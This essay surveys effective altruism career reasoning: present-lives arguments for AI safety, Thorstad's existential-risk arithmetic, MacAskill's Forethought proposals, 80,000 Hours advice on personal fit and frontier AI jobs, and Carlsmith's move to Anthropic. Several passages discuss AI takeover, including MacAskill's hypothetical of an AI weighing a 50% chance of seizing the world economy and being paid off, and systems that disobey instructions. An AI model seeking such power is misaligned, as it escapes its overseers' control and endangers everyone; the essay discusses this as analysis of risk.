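Someone who finds longtermism too speculative may still have reason to work on AI safety. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued on the EA Forum in 2022 that introductions to EA should drop the philosophy of future generations. Nanda's reasoning was that anyone who accepts at least a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI in their lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance from engineered pandemics, has sufficient reason to work on these risks under most moral views. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case that year in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, pointing out that a hostile AI might kill the reader and everyone the reader knows, which is alarming enough without mentioning the year 30,000. Alexander thought longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would seldom disagree in practice, except on projects that pay off over centuries,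 such as slightly faster growth or gradual changes in values.

In the illustrative figures for AI, one extra person in a field of 1,000 cuts extinction risk by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. According to 80,000 Hours, public agencies in rich countries will often spend over $1 million to save a life. At $1 million per life, the reduction is worth $8 billion. Even a US government that cared only about its own 340 million people should value it at about $340 million.

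The comparison with earning to give for global health is closer, since a banker's donations might save about 400 children over a career. If the risk from AI is 0.5% instead of 10%, the safety worker's figure also falls to 400. Measuring the field by its $1 billion of spending instead of its staff cuts that figure by another factor of ten, to 40.

The figure also assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone and that it comes soon. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever would be an existential catastrophe, but might kill relatively few people. And if the danger is spread over the next hundred years, many people now alive will have died of other causes before it arrives. The present-lives argument is therefore strongest for someone who expects AGI within a decade or two and thinks the risk of extinction is at least a few per cent.

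For that person, Nanda and Alexander are right that longtermism is unnecessary, at least when comparing AI safety with global health. The case is harder to make against factory farming, because someone who gives animals' suffering substantial weight but ignores future generations could easily rank factory farming above AI.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people matter and that the risks are high, and still denies that reducing them has astronomical value. In the simplest model in the paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each century carries the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of everything afterwards is:

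> v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

Suppose people now cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival rises by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *v/r*, or *fv*. Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only as much as one extra century of life. The level of risk cancels out, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to save.

At a 10% risk of extinction per century, humanity could expect about ten more generations after this one. If each had eight billion people, the extra AI safety worker would save about 80,000 future lives in expectation. With a million generations, the worker would save eight billion.

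In a later paper, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues that longtermists often make this error by ignoring the risks that remain after they deal with one. He says they also tend to discuss the total risk over a very long period instead of the risk in each century, which hides how safe the world would have to become. For an even chance of surviving a million centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk below about one in 1.4 million per century. Finally, he objects that they assume future populations will be as large as resources allow, although people may choose to have fewer children.

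Longtermists usually answer that the present is a "time of perils", a short dangerous period after which the risk will fall to almost nothing. If it fell to one in a million per century, the expected future would again contain a million generations. MacAskill's argument about growth gives the time-of-perils view some support. Technology cannot keep advancing at the present rate for thousands of years, so the present is probably unusual. But slower progress would not remove the dangerous technologies that already existed. Settling other solar systems might help more, since one disaster would be less likely to reach them all, though a hostile AI might be able to follow.

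Some work could also lower the risk in every later century. If researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI and people kept using it, the benefit would continue after 2100. Thorstad's simplest model excludes this possibility by assumption, and this possibility is the best reason to think that AI safety work is worth more than the model implies.

A longtermist can add that the hypothesis need not be likely, because even a 1% chance that the danger soon ends would give the safety worker 80 million expected future lives. Thorstad responds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that multiplying a huge number by a guessed probability does not supply any. MacAskill shares some of this unease, and told Cowen that he gets off "the train to crazy town" before tiny probabilities of infinite value decide what he should do. A 1% chance is not tiny in that sense, but nobody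 has good grounds for choosing 1% over 0.001%.

Thorstad's arithmetic doesn't change the figure of 8,000 present lives, and even the pessimistic model adds ten times as many future ones. But his arithmetic seriously weakens the claim that existential risk outweighs everything else by a factor of millions.

### What MacAskill has recommended since

MacAskill now works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover as one of several "grand challenges". Others include concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space.

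MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) turns this into career advice. He argues that EA should take on the whole task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well. He thinks someone who starts working on a neglected problem, such as AI-assisted coups, AI welfare or AI persuasion, will generally do more good than one more person in technical safety or safety-related governance. He also thinks these neglected problems together matter at least as much as technical alignment and engineered pandemics. They have almost no training programmes, while technical safety has several fellowships, and some employers there offer new researchers around $1 million a year, including shares.

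This argument from neglectedness has the usual weakness that a field may be empty because newcomers cannot yet do much in it. MacAskill acknowledges that the new areas have few organisations to join, so he expects most people to take other paths for now and perhaps switch later. He suggests that about 15% of people in EA should work outside its established causes at first, rising to 30% or more. He also accepts that his main arguments may look very weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is highly probable.

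In January 2026, he and Guive Assadi gave the change a theoretical basis in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. They reject the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people who care about the long term should aim only to reduce existential risk. The principle would make sense if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. They think many likely futures fall in between, and that people could improve the values and institutions that become fixed this century even where survival is not in question.

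The character of AI systems has become his leading example. In an interview recorded that February, he told Wiblin (2026) that AI may come to do most of the world's work and advise heads of state, while a handful of companies decide how it behaves. He would give it mild "prosocial drives" without having it promote a particular moral view. The first project in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, which he wrote with Moorhouse, is an independent organisation to test AI character.

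MacAskill also wants developers to make AI systems risk-averse. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, only an offer of more than $500 trillion would persuade it not to try. A risk-averse AI might settle for far less, just as people with comfortable lives seldom join rebellions. He concedes that such an AI would need some reason to believe that humans would pay.

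His most recent proposals concern money as well as jobs. In October 2026, he and Mia Taylor discussed in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* why donors might spend on AI labour during a period of very rapid AI progress. If AI systems can do the research by then, money saved now could pay for some of the work the field currently has to recruit people to do, which would strengthen the case for earning to give.

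The new priorities depend on longtermism to different degrees. Coups and AI takeover threaten people alive today, so someone who cares only about those people has reason to work on either. Much of the benefit of governing space, or of choosing which institutions become permanent, would go to people born long afterwards, so MacAskill's advice to work on these problems relies on the longtermism that Nanda and Alexander wanted to leave out.

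## Choosing a job: personal fit, timing and frontier AI companies

Someone who has decided to work on AI still has to choose a job, and the best choice depends partly on their abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines a person's fit as their long-term productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the people likely to take it. Fit then acts as a multiplier:

> total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

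Suppose the top 30% of workers in a field produce twice as much as the average. A person who expects to be in that group in one job and average in another should choose the first, unless the average worker in the second job does more than twice as much good as the average worker in the first.

The problem rubric applies the same idea on its logarithmic scale. It gives 0 points to someone actively unsuited to a field, 2 for a reasonable fit and 4 to someone who could become a world leader in it. Each two-point step represents a tenfold difference in impact, so an exceptional worker does ten times as much good as a reasonable one. Exceptional fit for a problem that scores 24 therefore gives the same total, 28, as reasonable fit for one that scores 26. The rubric probably overestimates the impact of people with bad fit. 80,000 Hours warns that people who find an area totally demotivating will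 have almost no impact there, but a score of 0 still implies a tenth of the impact of a reasonable worker.

### How much people differ, and who can tell in advance

According to the guidance that accompanies the rubric, top performers have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. The study 80,000 Hours quotes most as evidence is one of expert performance, in which the top 10% of workers made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. On those figures, the average member of the top tenth produced between 6 and 17 times as much as the median worker, which is at the low end of the claimed range. The study also gives a factor of 100, but between the most and least productive people.

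80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review of the academic research, found that the spread in productivity varies greatly between occupations. Around 1% of the founders in one start-up programme held 80% of the equity. In many ordinary jobs, the top 10% account for only about a quarter of output, so each produces 2.5 times the average. The spread is wider where work is complex and autonomous, where any number of people can use the result, or where every step of a task has to succeed. For example, a person who gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes the task 35% of the time, compared with 60% for someone who gets each step right 95% of the time. AI safety research probably resembles other science, where the differences are large. Much of the field's office work is probably closer to an ordinary job.

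Luck and popularity explain some of the gap. For example, researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite, so citation counts can exaggerate differences in ability. A person choosing a career can use only the predictable part of the gap. The review found the clearest evidence of predictability in science, where school students' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict their later publications.

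Even employers predict performance poorly. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a meta-analysis covering a century of research on selection tests. Structured interviews were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.33 for work samples, 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience. If scores and performance are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.42 means that the higher-scoring of two candidates is the better worker about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The older article on fit gave correlations of 0.5 to 0.65 for the best predictors.

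Few students can therefore know in advance that they deserve four points for fit. 80,000 Hours recommends testing fit in small steps before committing to an internship or degree, starting with a few hours of reading, then conversations with people in the field, then a project of one to four weeks. It also suggests applying for many jobs as an experiment, because employers have seen more people succeed and fail than the applicant has.

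### Replaceability and the needs of a group

Fit also affects how easily an employer could replace someone. Suppose a safety organisation hires a researcher who does 10 units of useful work a year, and the runner-up would have done 8. If the runner-up leaves the field, the hire adds 2 units. If the runner-up takes another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the hire adds the full 10. Replaceability therefore depends on whether a field is short of jobs or short of capable people. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) calls replaceability "usually too hard to model" to be an important factor. Ignoring replaceability is reasonable where good posts stay empty, but it overstates the impact of someone who narrowly beats several similar applicants.

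80,000 Hours also advises many people at once, and they cannot all choose as if only one extra person were joining a field. Under the rubric, a tenfold increase in a problem's workforce lowers its score by two points, which would erase a two-point lead. 80,000 Hours therefore tells groups that coordinate to spread across several problems and to consider who is relatively better at what. The EA Forum's *Personal fit* entry notes that a person may then do more for the group in a job that suits them less. Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good in research and 9 in policy, while Ben would do 8 in research and 3 in policy. Research suits both of them best, but if Ana takes the policy job and Ben the research job, they do 17 units in total, compared with 13 if they swapped.

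### Building skills or acting now

Career capital means skills, contacts and credentials that let a person do more good later. 80,000 Hours observes that most people are most productive between 40 and 60, which is a reason to build career capital early. Short AI timelines are a reason to hurry, since skills that mature in 2040 are of little use if people make the decisive choices about AI in 2030.

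In an interview for 80,000 Hours in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress. Forecasters with good records had told Todd there was about a 10% chance that AI would start to automate AI research that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of automation by the end of 2028 at 60%. Todd still doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest scenario, because influence varies greatly with career stage, and a new graduate has hardly any to use now compared with a senior government official.

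Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a graduate can do one unit of good a year now, or train for four years and then do three units a year. Training does more good if the chance to influence AI lasts more than six years. If it lasts three years, starting now does 3 units of good and training does none. If it lasts fifteen, starting now does 15 and training does 33. Even with an 80% chance of the three-year case and a 20% chance of the fifteen-year case, training has the higher expected value, by 6.6 units to 5.4. But an official who does ten units a year, and could do eleven after two years of study, would do more good by studying only if the chance lasted more than 22 years.

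This assumes that a year's work is equally valuable in both cases. If AGI comes early, fewer people will be ready for it, so each of them may matter more, which favours starting now. AI might also automate a skill before the graduate has finished learning it. Todd advises learning skills that are hard to automate or that become more valuable alongside AI, such as management and judgement in messy situations. Toby Ord told Wiblin that broad uncertainty does not justify believing whichever forecast suits one's existing plans.

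Todd also argues that AI safety needs many people without technical training. In surveys by 80,000 Hours, many organisations said their biggest shortage was in operations, which includes management, accounting, hiring and finding offices. Todd considers communications another large gap and sees a continuing need for people in policy and government. Work on concentration of power, for instance, largely needs people who understand politics and institutions. Todd says newcomers can get into such roles within a couple of months.

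The surveys are good evidence that employers struggle to fill these posts, but weaker evidence that a particular newcomer will get one. An organisation can badly need an experienced manager and still reject most of the graduates who apply.

### The case for and against frontier AI companies

The hardest choice is whether to work for a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable AI models. Such a job might reduce the danger or add to it, and high personal fit magnifies the effect either way. For example, a role with a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm has an expected value of 2 units for an average worker and 10 for someone five times as productive. If the chance of doing good is actually 45%, the more productive person does 5 units of harm in expectation but still gets full marks for fit under the rubric.

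80,000 Hours first published its advice on working at frontier AI companies in June 2023 and decided to revise it in May 2024. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80000_Hours and Koehler, 2024) explains that the revision followed events that had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, but he returned within days and replaced the board. Several senior safety staff then resigned, reportedly because OpenAI had not given their team the computing power it had promised. OpenAI also used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it.

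The page's current verdict is "it's complicated". It has changed little since August 2024 and still lists the leading companies "as of summer 2024", so readers need newer information about the companies.

80,000 Hours draws on three surveys of people it regards as experts. The first was about whether people worried about AI should be open to jobs that make it more capable. One respondent argued that about 6,000 authors had attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more person would hardly speed up the field, but might learn enough to become a leader in safety. 80,000 Hours does not rule out this argument, but is wary of it because people could use it to justify unethical work. Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid in a field as small as AI safety. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president,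 Daniela Amodei.

The case for joining a frontier AI company is strongest for jobs aimed directly at reducing the dangers of AI: safety research, work on the company's safety policies, some governance roles, and security work to prevent model theft. Staff can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, work with the people who will decide whether to adopt their methods, and gain some of the best career capital in the field. A cautious company may also influence its rivals. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies.

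Most jobs at frontier AI companies mainly help to build powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid such jobs unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about its success. It includes sales, communications and operations in this category, so someone with the skills Todd recommends could do good at a safety nonprofit but harm at a frontier company. Safety research can also speed up AI development. For example, training models on human feedback made them more useful as well as easier to control.

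80,000 Hours disputes some applicants' argument that taking a harmful job makes no difference because someone else would take it. It says that a company usually picks the person it expects to do the work best, so the runner-up would probably have done less harm. It adds that common-sense morality forbids doing harm even when someone else would do it anyway.

A job can also change the person who takes it. Colleagues may persuade them to worry less, and high pay may make it hard to leave. 80,000 Hours suggests keeping friends outside the company and having enough savings to quit. Anthropic's temporary limits on selling shares give employees another reason to stay.

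### Carlsmith's decision and the split over Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith candidly explained the decision to leave Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years, much of it spent studying AI risk, and join Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Carlsmith believed that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

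Carlsmith nonetheless judged that Anthropic was probably good for the world. He thought the AI industry would be worse without it, and that it could set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of what it found and support regulation. He was less sure of this judgment than he would have liked, but thought a person could do good even inside a harmful company.

One objection to the job itself was that better instructions would not prevent an AI takeover if most of the risk comes from systems that disobey their instructions. Carlsmith gave this some weight, but replied that a system might also cause a disaster by following badly written instructions, and that the content of the instructions affects other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power. He accepted that he would add to a worrying concentration of safety researchers at one company. To protect his independence,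 he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He also worried that joining would signal too much trust in the company, and wrote the essay partly to make clear how limited his endorsement was.

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it anyway. This is the argument that 80,000 Hours rejects for individuals, applied to a whole company. It works only if Anthropic behaves better than whoever would replace it, so the case for joining depends heavily on the company's conduct.

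Some of Anthropic's former allies no longer trust its conduct. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. The company told Nolan that it had tried to start a "race to the top on safety" and that it remained true to that vision.

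Adler's acquaintances are not a representative sample, and Anthropic still employs many people who take the risks seriously. But the company has grown from a small group of safety researchers to more than 5,000 employees, so each new employee has less chance of shaping its culture. The value of the work is a stronger reason to take a job there than the hope of pushing the company to act responsibly.

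### Evidence on whether the advice works

In earlier annual reviews, 80,000 Hours counted "significant plan changes". A change counted if someone said they had shifted their career plans because of the organisation and expected to do more good as a result. Staff then graded the changes by the counterfactual impact they expected from each. The method depends on people knowing what they would otherwise have done, and on 80,000 Hours judging its own success.

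The latest full review, 80,000 Hours (2025), covers 2023 to mid-2025 and mostly reports on each service separately. The organisation knows of 142 people, including volunteers and grant recipients, who found an opportunity through its job board in 2024. That year the board published about 5,500 vacancies and received 960,000 clicks. The organisation thinks the true number of people could be up to three times higher, because people report late or not at all. But some of them would have found the same job elsewhere, and others took a job that a similar candidate would otherwise have filled.

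The headhunting service tries harder to measure its counterfactual impact. Since 2023 it has run 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which its help made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. In 15 cases in 2025, the employer had not been considering the candidate, and the candidate had not applied by another route. 80,000 Hours infers that these jobs would probably have stayed empty. However, the evidence shows only that the employers would not otherwise have hired those candidates, and they might have found someone else.

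The advisers held 1,317 calls in 2024, about one for every seven applications, and users rated the calls 6 out of 7 for usefulness. 80,000 Hours also spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, but found that they were not attracting promising users cheaply enough, so it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. The cut is an encouraging sign that the organisation acts on bad results, though it admits that its review is "more positively framed" than it would otherwise have been. According to its *Organisational reviews*, shorter updates every six months have since replaced these in-depth reviews.

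In the 2024 EA Survey, 34% of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to do good. The survey reached people still involved in the movement, so it would have missed many who followed the advice, failed to find work and left. The success stories 80,000 Hours added to its site during the review period include Ethan Perez, who works on safety at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind. Someone who thinks safety researchers lend those companies undeserved credibility could consider the same careers failures.

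80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* lists errors going back to 2012, including unanswered emails and the promotion of Sam Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give before FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried had seemed exceptionally well suited to making money, and the harm was correspondingly large. The 2023 edition of the career guide emphasized avoiding harm more and presented him as a cautionary tale.

The organisation has published much less about people whom its advice did not help. Its 2025 review gives no figure for those who retrained or applied for jobs without finding one. On the EA Forum, applicants have described how hard and frustrating it is to get hired by EA organisations, and some feel that the movement undervalues other ways of doing good. An estimate of what the advice achieves should subtract the months lost to unsuccessful applications.
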